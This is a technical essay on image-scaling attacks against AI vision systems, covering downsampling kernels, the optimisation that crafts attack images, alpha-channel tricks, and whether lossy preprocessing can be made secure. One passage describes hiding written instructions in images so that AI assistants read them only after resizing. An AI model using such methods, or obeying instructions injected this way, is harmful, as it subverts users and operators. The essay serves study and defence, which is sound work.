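# Can Lossy Input Preprocessing Be Made Secure? Downsampling, Low-Pass Filters and Their Limits

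## How images are shrunk before a model sees them, and how that is exploited

Software that uses an AI model to interpret images usually resizes each picture first, and sometimes blurs or compresses it too. Any fixed operation that runs before the model receives the input is a preprocessing step. Most of these steps are lossy, meaning that many different inputs give the same output, so nobody can work back from the output to the input. Downsampling is the most common example. A downsampler is an algorithm that turns a large image into a smaller one, so the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees when viewing the original.

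The difference hardly matters with ordinary photographs. In an image-scaling attack, someone designs the large image so that the small one shows something else.

### Why systems resize images

Many image classifiers accept only one input size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine popular deep learning models, and all of them had a fixed input size, from 32 by 32 pixels for LeNet-5 to 299 by 299 for Inception V3 and V4. Even a developer who controls the camera may have to resize its images. Nvidia's sample self-driving model took images of 200 by 66 pixels, and none of the cameras Nvidia recommended for it produced that size.

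Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, a security company's post from August 2025, says that fixed sizes have become less common but that the systems around a model may still impose limits. Cost is one reason, because current models cut an image into small square patches and process each patch as a token, the unit by which providers bill. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude models gives a maximum long edge of 1,568 or 2,576 pixels, depending on the model, and a cap on tokens. By default, Anthropic shrinks most images that exceed either limit. Under the lower limits, it reduces a 3840 by 2160 image to 1456 by 819. OpenAI reduces a 2048 by 2048 image to 1600 by 1600 for GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting, but its "original" setting leaves all but enormous images at full size. Google's *Media resolution* offers developers budgets from 280 to 2,240 tokens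 per image and describes the choice as a trade-off between detail on one side and speed and cost on the other.

Shrinking is usually measured by the scaling ratio, the source width divided by the output width. For the 3840-pixel image above, it is about 2.6. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6000 by 6000 image that "high" detail reduces to 2,500 patches, or 1600 by 1600 pixels, for a ratio of 3.75. Whoever uploads the image chooses its size and so can strongly influence the ratio. An image of 8000 by 8000 pixels, the largest dimensions Anthropic accepts, would shrink by a factor of about 7 on the lower tier.

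### Sampling, kernels and aliasing

A pixel is one dot of an image. In the common 8-bit format, its brightness is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (the maximum), and a colour image holds three such numbers per pixel. Sampling means taking values at regular intervals. For example, keeping the first, fifth and ninth pixels from a row of twelve gives a scaling ratio of 4. In two dimensions, each output pixel at that ratio corresponds to a 4 by 4 block of source pixels.

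Most downsamplers place a kernel, a set of weights, over the source row, multiply each pixel under it by its weight and add up the results. Then they move the kernel along by the scaling ratio and repeat. The kernel width is the number of source pixels that the weights span in one direction. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a row of nine pixels and a kernel of width 2. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth source pixels. The second falls exactly on the seventh and copies it. The other six source pixels have no influence on the output.

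Skipping pixels is safe only if the image has no important detail between the samples. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, reconstructing a signal from samples requires a sampling rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency. A downsampler that keeps one pixel in four therefore cannot preserve patterns that repeat more often than every eight pixels, its Nyquist limit.

Detail beyond the limit shows up as false coarse detail because the samples are too sparse to capture it. This is called aliasing. For example, if the brightness along a row of pixels runs 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 and then repeats, keeping every fourth pixel gives 0, 200, 150, 100, 50, 0. The rising slope has become a falling one, and the pattern now repeats every twenty source pixels instead of every five.

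The standard remedy is a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. Averaging each pixel in that row with its four nearest neighbours makes every value away from the ends 100, so sampling returns an even grey. This loses the original pattern but doesn't create a false one. Engineers call low-pass filtering anti-aliasing when it comes before sampling.

### Five common downsamplers

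Imaging libraries offer a short menu of algorithms, which differ mainly in their kernels.

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies the closest source pixel and ignores the rest. Bilinear scaling, the default in several deep learning frameworks, takes a weighted average of the nearest 2×2 block of pixels, with more weight on the closer ones. Bicubic scaling uses a 4×4 block and takes its weights from a cubic curve, so the pixels near the centre still dominate. Lanczos scaling uses a longer, rippling curve in which some weights are negative. In OpenCV, a widely used imaging library, it covers an 8×8 block. Area scaling sets each output pixel to the unweighted average of its block of source pixels, which makes it a simple low-pass filter.

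A scaling algorithm with the same name can behave differently in different programs. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear kernel at a width of 2 whatever the scaling ratio, while the Python library Pillow widened it in proportion. At a ratio of 4, bilinear scaling along a row computes each output pixel from at most two input pixels in OpenCV and from eight in Pillow.

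All five are linear: apart from rounding, each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels. The libraries also resize in one direction and then the other, which allows a compact description of the whole operation:

D = L · S · R

Here S is the source image as a grid of numbers with m rows and n columns, and D is the output with m′ rows and n′ columns. The n-by-n′ matrix R combines columns to shrink the width, and the m′-by-m matrix L combines rows to shrink the height. Xiao and colleagues give the weights for Pillow's bilinear scaling from four pixels to two. The weights are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 for the first output pixel, and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second. A row of 0, 70, 140, 210 therefore becomes 50, 160.

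L and R depend on the algorithm and the two image sizes, not on the picture, so an attacker can work them out once and reuse them. The attacker doesn't need to read the library's source code. Xiao and colleagues recovered the weights by scaling an image that was black except for a white diagonal, then reading the brightness of the result.

### One row by hand

Suppose a nearest-neighbour downsampler shrinks a row of twelve light grey pixels (brightness 200) to three by keeping every fourth pixel, starting with the first. An attacker can make the output black by changing only the three pixels that the downsampler keeps.

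| | Brightness values |
|---|---|
| Original row | 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 200 |
| Altered row | 0 200 200 200 0 200 200 200 0 200 200 200 |
| Output from the altered row | 0 0 0 |

The output is completely black even though nine of the twelve pixels are unchanged. In two dimensions, the attacker needs to change an even smaller share of the pixels. Shrinking a 12 by 12 image to 3 by 3 in the same way keeps only 9 of 144 pixels, so an attacker can control the entire output by changing about 6% of the image. In signal processing terms, the attacker deliberately causes aliasing by adding fine detail at the pixels that will be sampled.

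However, a black image is hard to hide in a light grey one, because a viewer who looked closely would see a grid of dark dots. Xiao and colleagues warn of this for a white source and a black target. Real attacks work best when the two pictures are closer in brightness. Wider kernels also complicate the attack, because the attacker has to control a weighted sum instead of overwriting one pixel.

### What the attack requires

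Three images define an attack. The source image is what the viewer should see, the target image is what the model should receive, and the attack image is the crafted file that has to do both jobs. Quiring and colleagues state the two conditions for success:

- The downsampled attack image must match the target.
- The full-size attack image must still look like the source.

Without the second condition, the problem is trivial because the attacker could paste the target over the source, although anyone who looked at the file would notice.

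These conditions define an optimisation problem. The attack image is S + Δ, where Δ is the change to each pixel. The attacker looks for the Δ with the smallest sum of squares that keeps every pixel of L · (S + Δ) · R within a small tolerance of the target and every pixel of S + Δ between 0 and 255. Standard quadratic programming software can solve this. To save computation, attackers treat the vertical and horizontal directions separately and solve for one column or row at a time. A small sum of squares is only a proxy for looking the same to a person, so Quiring and colleagues also asked people what they could see.

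The attacker has to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but does not need to know the model, its training data or its internal features, because the model may receive a clear picture of something other than what the full-size image shows. An adversarial example is different because it is an input changed slightly to make the model itself produce an error, whether or not the input is resized.

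Keeping the two settings secret offers little protection. In 2019 Xiao and colleagues considered output sizes from 201 to 300 pixels, two libraries and three algorithms, which made 600 combinations. They hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in each probe image so that each animal would appear under only one combination, and 150 images therefore covered all 600. They inferred the settings of commercial vision services run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent from the labels those services returned. Some providers now make part of this search unnecessary. Anthropic, for example, publishes code that computes the exact size to which it resizes an image, so that developers can match up coordinates. Other operations before resizing, such as cropping or filtering, can spoil the attacker's calculation, but Xiao and colleagues believe an attacker who knows the details can often compensate.

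### Where the idea came from

The attack dates from the preprint *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017). It starts with a 4 by 4 image that nearest-neighbour scaling reduces to 2 by 2. Only a quarter of the pixels reach the output, so an attacker can fill the rest, which the preprint calls "camouflaging regions", with anything. In the main demonstration, a sample program for the Caffe framework shrank a 672 by 224 pixel image that looked like sheep to 224 by 224, and the classifier labelled it a white wolf. The researchers did not yet have an automatic way to produce such images, and described the work as preliminary.

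*Seeing is Not Believing*, presented at USENIX Security in 2019 by a team that included two of the preprint's authors, supplied the matrix form and the automatic method. The team also tested the attack by hiding the same sheep in 935 pictures that contained no sheep or similar animals. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every picture. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with over 90% confidence.

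More recent attacks hide written instructions instead of pictures of animals. Trail of Bits used hidden instructions against deployed AI assistants. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated images whose hidden text commercial models missed at 512 by 512 pixels but read after Lanczos scaling to 64 by 64. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 and 17.68% at 128 by 128.

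### Can a better downsampler stop it?

In 2017 Xiao and colleagues gave the first advice on defence, suggesting bicubic scaling as more robust than the defaults. But the 2019 follow-up paper produced working attacks on bicubic scaling in all three frameworks it examined, and Baidu's service, one of the services fooled every time, appeared to be using it. The team had not yet verified attacks on area or Lanczos scaling, but cautioned that this was not evidence that those methods were safe.

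Quiring and colleagues claim a defence that "prevents all possible attack variants". They base this on the mathematics of downsamplers, which are short lists of known weights and so can be analysed fully, unlike neural networks. If the attack works because a few pixels carry nearly all the weight, the defender can identify those pixels and either spread the weight evenly, as area scaling does, or rebuild the pixels from their neighbours with a median filter before scaling. The researchers report that the defences held up even against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

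Trail of Bits is much more sceptical. It accepts that some algorithms are more vulnerable than others, but says that trying to find the least vulnerable algorithm and implementation is "not a robust approach", especially since attacks are not restricted to the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic methods that its own tool targets. It would rather that systems did not downscale images at all and limited the size of uploads instead.

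These positions conflict only in part, because they address different cases. Quiring and colleagues tested attempts to replace one whole photograph with another, and their reconstruction filter is a purpose-built addition to the downsampler. Trail of Bits is writing about the choice among existing algorithms, in systems where a line of text hidden in the dark part of a picture may be enough to do damage. Still, the two positions suggest different diagnoses. A better kernel or filter can fix the problem if it comes from kernels that give most pixels no weight. But if the problem is discarding information at all, a patient enough attacker can exploit any downsampler, and there is no point in searching for a safe one.

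## Does losing information make a step exploitable?

The view that discarding information is itself the flaw rests on a short argument:

1. The step maps many inputs to the same output.
2. The step is fixed, and the attacker knows exactly what it does.
3. Some inputs that share an output mean different things to a person.
4. Therefore an attacker can choose among those inputs and submit one that a person reads one way and the model another.

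The premises are reasonable. A lossy step, by definition, maps many inputs to the same output. Attackers usually know the step because the main imaging libraries are open source, although a defender can try to deny them that knowledge with randomness or secrecy. Different pages of small print can also become the same grey smear when shrunk to thumbnails.

The argument does prove something about every downsampler, but it does not prove that an image-scaling attack is always possible.

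### How much a downsampler discards

At a scaling ratio of 4, a downsampler turns each block of 16 source pixels into one. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256^16 possible blocks but only 256 possible outputs. On average, 256^15 blocks, or about 1.3 × 10^36, share each output. All the inputs that a step maps to a given output form that output's preimage set. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to the layers of a neural network and names subsampling as one reason a preimage set contains more than one input.

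The common downsamplers are linear, which gives their preimage sets a simple shape. Write the source image as a list x of n pixel values, the target as a list t of m values, and the downsampler as an m-by-n matrix M, so that shrinking x gives Mx. Suppose that x₀ is one image that shrinks to t, and that v is any pattern that shrinks to zero everywhere, so Mv = 0. Then

M(x₀ + v) = Mx₀ + Mv = t + 0 = t

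and x₀ + v shrinks to t as well. Every image in the preimage set has this form, because the difference between two images that shrink to t must itself shrink to zero. The patterns v make up the null space of M. By the rank–nullity theorem, the dimension of the null space is n minus the rank of M, and the rank cannot exceed m, the number of rows. The preimage set is therefore a flat space of dimension at least n − m.

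Reducing an 896 by 896 image to 224 by 224 takes each colour channel from n = 802,816 pixels to m = 50,176. An attacker therefore has at least 752,640 independent directions per channel in which to alter the image without changing the output. For example, area scaling that averages four pixels into one returns 100 for each of the rows (100, 100, 100, 100), (50, 150, 50, 150) and (0, 200, 0, 200).

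Counting dimensions ignores the limits on pixel brightness, which must be between 0 and 255. Two scaling methods can therefore lose the same number of dimensions but differ greatly in which inputs produce a given output. Nearest-neighbour scaling and area scaling, for example, both lose 15 dimensions when they reduce 16 pixels to one. If the target pixel is black, nearest-neighbour scaling needs just the pixel it copies to be black. The other 15 can take any value, which allows 256^15 blocks, including some that are almost entirely white. Area scaling rounds to 0 only if the average is below 0.5, so the 16 brightness values must add up to 7 or less. Only 245,157 blocks meet that condition, and they all look black.

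### Sharing an output is not enough

A collision is a pair of inputs that share an output. Every image-scaling attack involves one, because the attack image and an honest full-size version of the target both shrink to the same image. But a collision alone doesn't make an attack possible. One of the images that shrink to the target must also look like the source, and the attacker must be able to find it. We can't tell whether either condition is met by counting collisions. In the black-pixel example, area scaling has many collisions, but none of them would let an attacker pass off a black block as a white one.

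Adding a pattern from the downsampler's null space changes what the viewer sees but not the model's input. An image-scaling attack must instead change the model's input while leaving the picture looking the same to the viewer. Lost information helps with this only indirectly, by giving the attacker more candidate images to choose from. The attack's success depends on how close the nearest candidate is to the source, which depends on how the downsampler distributes its weights. Quiring and colleagues similarly note that when pixels are densely weighted, an attacker may still produce the target, but only by visibly changing the source.

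It helps to separate two kinds of harm:

- In a hidden omission, the viewer sees something that the model does not receive. Fine lettering whose light and dark pixels average out to the background is an example.
- In a hidden insertion, the model receives something that the viewer does not see. The sheep that became a wolf was one, and so are hidden written instructions.

The general argument is sound for omissions. Any linear downsampler has a null space, and solving simultaneous equations is enough to find patterns in it. This matters when a model is used to check images, because someone can show people content that the model never receives. But the argument does not show that insertions are possible, and most of the concern about image scaling is about insertions.

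### A definition of a secure step

"Looks the same" needs an exact meaning before anyone can prove that a step is safe. Let f be the step. Let d be a stated measure of how different two full-size images look, and δ the largest difference that still counts as looking the same. Let e measure how different two outputs are, and ε be the largest difference that counts as harmless. The step is secure, relative to those choices, if nobody who knows f can feasibly find, with more than a negligible chance of success, two images x and x′ such that

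d(x, x′) ≤ δ and e(f(x), f(x′)) > ε.

In other words, images that look the same must produce nearly the same output. In an image-scaling attack, x is the source and x′ is the attack image.

This definition covers insertions. For omissions, both inequalities are reversed, so the attacker looks for images that look different but have nearly the same output. A useful step has to be reasonably secure against both. For example, a step that turned every image into the same grey square would be perfectly secure against insertions but would remove all of the image's content.

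Whether a step passes can depend on the choice of d. If d is the largest change to any single pixel, nearest-neighbour scaling passes because it only copies pixels and cannot enlarge a change. It fails if d is the average change per pixel. At a ratio of 4, an attacker can replace the entire output by rewriting one pixel in 16, so the average change in the input is only a sixteenth of that in the output. The average is the better guide here because viewers often overlook a sparse grid of altered pixels, even when each change is large.

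Researchers make such choices in published experiments too. Besides asking volunteers what they saw, Quiring and colleagues measured similarity with PSNR, which is expressed in decibels and is higher when two images are more alike. They counted an attack as a failure if the attack image scored below 15 decibels against the source. That threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 45 brightness levels per pixel (as a root mean square), so it is lenient toward the attacker. They also checked whether a classifier's top five predictions for the shrunken attack image overlapped with its top five for the target. Their claim to have stopped every variant of the attack depends on measures like these.

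### Loss without exploits, and exploits without loss

Some lossy steps satisfy the definition. One example is rounding each brightness value down to the nearest even number. On a 224 by 224 greyscale image, this maps 2^50,176 inputs to every output, but two images that share an output differ by at most one level at any pixel, so nobody could tell them apart. The step can't magnify a hidden change much either, because if no pixel of the input changes by more than δ, no pixel of the output changes by more than δ + 1. Even though the step is fixed and public, no attacker can gain more than a shift of a level or two from it. The general argument fails here at its third premise, because inputs that share an output all mean the same thing.

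The cryptographic hash function SHA-256 is a different kind of counterexample. It reduces a file of practically any length to 256 bits, so there must be vast numbers of collisions, in which very different pictures produce the same output. The function is fixed and its specification is public, yet nobody is known to have found a single collision. An attacker therefore has no known way to choose among inputs that share an output.

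But SHA-256 achieves this by destroying the picture's visual content. Changing one pixel by one level produces an unrelated hash, so a model given only the hashes couldn't tell that two nearly identical photographs were alike. By the definition above, SHA-256 does as badly as possible on images that look the same, even though no attacker could steer its output towards a chosen target. It shows that losing information doesn't by itself make collisions easy to find, but it isn't usable as a downsampler.

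Transparency shows how a much smaller loss can be far more dangerous. Image formats such as PNG can store a fourth number for each pixel besides red, green and blue. This alpha value runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque), and a viewing program uses it to blend the picture with the background:

visible brightness = alpha × stored brightness + (1 − alpha) × background brightness

Many AI systems discard the alpha value. *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) examined 80 open-source vision models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 did so. OpenCV's standard function for reading images drops alpha by default.

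The attack needs no optimisation. The attacker puts the target in the stored colours, then chooses alpha values that make the blended picture look like the source. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), suppose the model should receive 0.1 and a viewer with a white background should see 0.7. The required alpha is (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.1), or one third, because 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.7. If the model should receive 0.2 at the next pixel, an alpha of 0.375 makes the viewer see 0.7 there too.

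Xia and Chen made 6,500 such images and report that every one succeeded. The model receives an intact copy of the target, which helps explain this result. In one example, ChatGPT read a speed-limit sign as 75 miles per hour where a person saw 20. Generating a 256 by 256 image took about 13 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the approach to video.

The method has three limits. Alpha lies between 0 and 1, so against a white background the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. The method works only in greyscale images or grey areas of colour images, because one alpha value cannot change red, green and blue independently. The disguise also depends on the background. Apple's Preview program uses a grey of about 0.59, on which the two pixels in the example would appear as roughly 0.43 and 0.44, leaving a faint trace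 of the hidden picture. Xia and Chen kept the hidden picture's brightness below 0.2 to suppress such traces. They also describe a detector based on the distribution of pixel brightness, which they say caught all their attack images.

This loss is exploitable because the viewer's software uses the number that the model's software discards. Blending every image with a white background before it reaches the model would also turn four numbers into three, but the result would match what a viewer with a white background sees, so the same amount of loss does not always make a step exploitable. Blending does not solve the problem if the model's background differs from the viewer's. Two of the Google services in the study blended images with black or white, and the researchers could still tailor attack images to them.

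A step can be exploitable even if it loses no information. For example, a brightness remapping might replace each value v with √(255 × v). If the program keeps fractions, squaring the result and dividing by 255 recovers the original value, so no two inputs share an output. The remapping leaves 0 at 0 but raises 4 to about 32. An attacker can therefore put lettering at brightness 4 on a black background, where it is invisible to most people on most screens, and the remapping will make it stand out clearly.

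Exploits come from differences between inputs that the step and the viewer treat unequally. Lost information is one common cause of this mismatch, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for an exploit.

### What a compressing function can keep

SHA-256 resists attack by keeping nothing recognisable from its input. Can a function keep something useful and still resist attack? Cryptographers have studied a version of this question using property-preserving hash functions. Such a function h shortens inputs x and y to digests h(x) and h(y). A separate procedure then uses the digests to answer one yes-or-no question about the pair, such as whether x and y differ in more than a certain number of positions. Because the digests are shorter than the inputs, some pairs may get a wrong answer.

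The older guarantee for such functions was that, for any two inputs chosen in advance, a randomly selected h would very rarely be wrong. That guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who picks the inputs after studying h, so *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) proposed stronger definitions. In the strictest one, the attacker receives a full description of h, as someone attacking an open-source imaging library would. The function is robust if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible chance of producing a pair of inputs for which the answer is wrong.

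They give the example of two authorities that compare compressed photographs of suspects' faces. Existing techniques could ensure that a small change in someone's appearance didn't prevent a match, but could not stop a person from deliberately altering her face to match the digest of someone quite different.

Boyle and colleagues then built a function that meets the strictest definition for Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of bits differ. The function takes the bits at each of a fixed list of overlapping sets of positions, runs each piece through an ordinary collision-resistant hash, and keeps the list of short results. To compare two inputs, it counts how many entries in their lists match. Inputs that differ in only a few positions have most of their pieces in common, so most entries match. If the inputs differ in many positions, most of the pieces differ, and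 an attacker could make those entries match only by finding collisions in the underlying hash.

So a fixed, public, lossy function can be both useful and secure, provided that the underlying hash is secure. However, the guarantee covers only pairs of inputs whose distance is clearly above or clearly below a threshold, and the threshold has to be small compared with the length of the input.

A robust function of this strict kind also requires cryptography. Boyle and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of properties, building one also means building a collision-resistant hash. Plain weighted sums are not enough. The researchers describe an efficient linear hash for Hamming distance that works well on inputs chosen in advance, then break it with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, which finds two very different inputs with the same digest.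 The same method finds changes to an input that leave an ordinary downsampler's output unchanged.

Keeping a linear function secret would not always prevent attacks for long. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) studied a system that estimates the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) from a fixed set of weighted sums. An attacker who knows the weights can submit either a vector of zeros or a large vector from the null space, for which every weighted sum is also zero. The system has to return the same estimate for both, so it must be badly wrong about one of them. Hardt and Woodruff's main result showed that an attacker who doesn't know the weights can still learn enough to cause frequent errors by submitting vectors and observing the estimates. The number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number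 of sums. The attack works even if there are nearly as many sums as entries in the vector.

Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, tightened the figure to about k² attempts against k fixed sums, apart from a logarithmic factor, when the estimates only need to be roughly right. The attack forces a run of answers in which close to half are wrong, even if the system knows the attacker's method and changes how it interprets the sums after every attempt. Known defences withstand about k² attempts, so they can be improved only a little. Neither result is about images. The attacker can submit vectors with negative or very large entries, which no image file would contain, and the system has to estimate a vector's length, not preserve an image's appearance. But the results show that hiding the weights of a linear compression doesn't make it safe for every purpose.

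For some sets of questions, no compressing function can preserve every answer, with or without cryptography. One such set asks "is bit i of the input a 1?" for every position i. Someone who could answer all of these correctly from the digest could rebuild the entire input. But if the digest is even one bit shorter than the input, some inputs must share a digest, and at least one question will get a wrong answer for one of them. Boyle and colleagues apply this reasoning to any set of questions whose answers determine the input. That includes "is the input larger than this number?", because asking it repeatedly with different numbers narrows the input down to a single value. Compression can still preserve coarse comparisons.

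Later work strengthened the positive results. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021) presents a function whose guarantee holds even when the attacker chooses both inputs after seeing the function. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, built a function that separates distances of at least a threshold t from all smaller distances. Its security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, a standard assumption in cryptography. They also prove a lower limit on the size of the digest and show that their digest is not far above it.

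Hamming distance suits bits better than brightness, because it counts a change from 100 to 101 the same as one from 0 to 255. In *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates*, Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025) describe their function as the first property-preserving hash based on the total change in brightness over all pixels. They wanted to replace perceptual hashes, which companies including Microsoft, Meta and Apple have used to recognise known images, and which attackers can evade with small alterations. Under their function, an altered copy that stays within the threshold t always counts as similar. The guarantee for dissimilar images is weaker. The researchers offer evidence that very different images rarely match by accident, but do not prove that an attacker cannot construct a match.

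The main obstacle is the size of the digest, which is t × log₂ n bits for an image with n values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values and takes up 6,272 bits, so the digest is shorter than the image only if t is below about 650, which is less than one brightness level per pixel. Speed is a smaller obstacle. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 1,000 blocks, a comparison took 0.013 seconds per block when the function tolerated a 1% change and up to 0.26 seconds at 14%, and a computer can process the blocks in parallel.

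None of these functions could replace a downsampler. A digest is useful for one fixed comparison between two images, such as checking whether an upload is a near copy of a known file. A vision model needs a picture because it has to handle questions that nobody chose in advance.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

The threshold of 650 levels also illustrates a problem with the measure itself. Brightening all 784 pixels by one level makes a total change of 784, which nobody would notice. Turning three black pixels white makes a total change of only 765, but the dots would be obvious. Any threshold high enough to allow the invisible change also allows the visible one.

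Research on neural networks has explored this conflict in detail. A model is too sensitive if a meaningless change to the input alters its answer, as in the familiar kind of adversarial example, and too invariant if a meaningful change leaves its answer the same. In a preprocessing step, excessive sensitivity allows hidden insertions and excessive invariance allows hidden omissions.

Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much an image can change without changing a classifier's output. They built a classifier that is reversible up to its last stage, which keeps 1,000 numbers, one per category, and discards the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a widely used network. They then combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the discarded numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph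 but produced the same probabilities as the first in all 1,000 categories. A slower method had a similar effect on a conventional network. The preimage sets of these classifiers therefore contain pictures of almost anything.

Reducing a classifier's excessive sensitivity can make its excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more open to invariance attacks than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on handwritten digits. One of the classifiers they attacked was mathematically proven to stay correct on at least 87% of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

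One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. The certified model agreed with the judges on 12% of the 50 images. The proof that the model's answer stays the same under any change of up to 0.4 was valid, but some of those changes turn one digit into another, so the answer should have changed.

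On automatically generated images whose digit had changed in the judges' eyes, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five models built for robustness, although several of those five were designed to resist other kinds of change. Handwritten digits are an unusually simple test, but the researchers chose them because no other image task yet had models with strong robustness. The same conflict in the measure appears in photographs. In one, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple produced the same total squared change as random noise that nobody could see.

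A better distance measure would resolve the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original problem. Suppose a measure placed every picture of a cat closer to every other picture of a cat than to anything else, and did the same for every category that people recognise. Anyone with that measure would already have a perfect classifier, because they could label any image correctly by keeping one labelled example per category and copying the label of the closest one.

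The same difficulty affects the definition of a secure step, because d is meant to represent human judgement. A proof of security has to use a simpler measure, such as average change or PSNR. The proof then holds only for that measure, and an attacker can look for images where the measure doesn't match a viewer's judgement.

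## How much an attacker must change: averaging and median filters

A viewer is likely to notice an image-scaling attack if the attacker has to alter the source heavily. The smallest change that makes the source shrink to the target is therefore a useful measure of how well a downsampler resists hidden insertions. For a linear downsampler, this minimum has an exact formula.

### The smallest change that works

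In the notation used earlier, the downsampler M shrinks the unaltered source x to Mx, but the attacker wants the target t. The attacker therefore needs a change Δ that makes up the difference:

MΔ = t − Mx = g

Here g is the gap, the list of amounts by which the output pixels have to move. Many changes satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest sum of squares is

Δ* = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹g

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix in front of g is the pseudo-inverse of M, and multiplying Δ* by M gives g, as required.

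No other solution is smaller than Δ*. Any two images with the same output differ by a pattern v that M maps to zero, so every other solution is Δ* + v for some nonzero v. Δ* is a combination of the rows of M, and v is at right angles to every row because Mv = 0. By Pythagoras's theorem, |Δ* + v|² = |Δ*|² + |v|², so adding v makes the change larger.

Attackers use quadratic programming to solve nearly the same problem as the formula, but the formula ignores the brightness limits of 0 and 255 and requires an exact match with the target. The brightness limits can only raise the minimum change, since they rule out some options. A tolerance on the match lowers it slightly.

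The formula becomes simple when the kernels don't overlap. Suppose that one output pixel has to move by g levels and that its kernel has weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The cheapest method changes each source pixel in proportion to its weight, and the squared changes add up to g² / (w₁² + w₂² + …). At a scaling ratio of β there are β² source pixels for each output pixel. The root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change per source pixel, is therefore

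|g| / (β × √(w₁² + w₂² + …))

PSNR is 20 × log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square change). The table gives the results for an attacker who wants to move every output pixel by 100 levels.

| Downsampler | Source pixels used per output pixel | Change at ratio 4 | PSNR at ratio 4 | Change at ratio 10 | PSNR at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 25 levels | 20 dB | 10 levels | 28 dB |
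| Bilinear with a fixed width of 2, centred midway between pixels | 4, equally weighted | 50 levels | 14 dB | 20 levels | 22 dB |
| Area | All, equally weighted | 100 levels | 8 dB | 100 levels | 8 dB |

With nearest-neighbour scaling at ratio 4, the attacker changes only one pixel in 16, by 100 levels. At ratio 10, the attacker changes only one in 100, and the PSNR rises above 25 decibels, which Quiring and colleagues treat as a strong match. Enlarging the source helps the attacker against any kernel of fixed width, but not against area scaling, where the attacker has to shift every pixel by the full 100 levels at any ratio.

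### The most a filter can demand

If an attacker wants to shift every output pixel by the same amount, no other set of weights can require a larger root-mean-square change to the source than area scaling does. Each kernel's weights must sum to one for a plain grey image to keep its brightness, so adding 100 to every source pixel adds 100 to every output pixel. The smallest root-mean-square change that achieves this shift therefore can't exceed 100, and area scaling already requires a change of 100.

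A related limit applies to the largest change at any single pixel. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, study faint patterns that people add to their own photographs to disrupt AI editing tools. The patterns have to survive when the tool shrinks the photograph. The researchers prove that if the scaling weights are non-negative and sum to one, no output pixel can change by more than the largest change in the source, because each output change is a weighted average of source changes. To change an output pixel by 100 levels, an attacker must therefore change at least one source pixel by 100 or more. This minimum is the same for nearest-neighbour and area scaling, but the two methods differ in how many source pixels must change that much.

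Guo and colleagues also show that, for area scaling at a whole-number ratio, copying the required output change to every pixel in its block reaches the limit exactly. This copying also minimizes the sum of squared changes. The root-mean-square change in the source then equals the root-mean-square gap between the target and the shrunken source, for any pair of images. The attack image therefore matches the source no better than the target matches the shrunken source. If the two small images are 9 decibels apart, the two large ones are too, and limits on pixel brightness can only make the match worse.

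Overlapping kernels can require more than this when the required change varies from one output pixel to the next. When Pillow's bilinear filter shrinks four pixels to two, its weights are 3/7, 3/7, 1/7 and 0 for the first output pixel, and 0, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second. Raising both outputs by 100 takes a root-mean-square change of about 99, almost the same as area scaling's 100. But raising the first by 100 and lowering the second by 100 takes about 137, because changing either of the two middle source pixels moves both outputs in the same direction. The smallest change that works is roughly +162, +108, −108 and −162, compared with +100, +100, −100 and −100 for area scaling. Few rows of pixels can change by the larger amounts and stay between 0 and 255.

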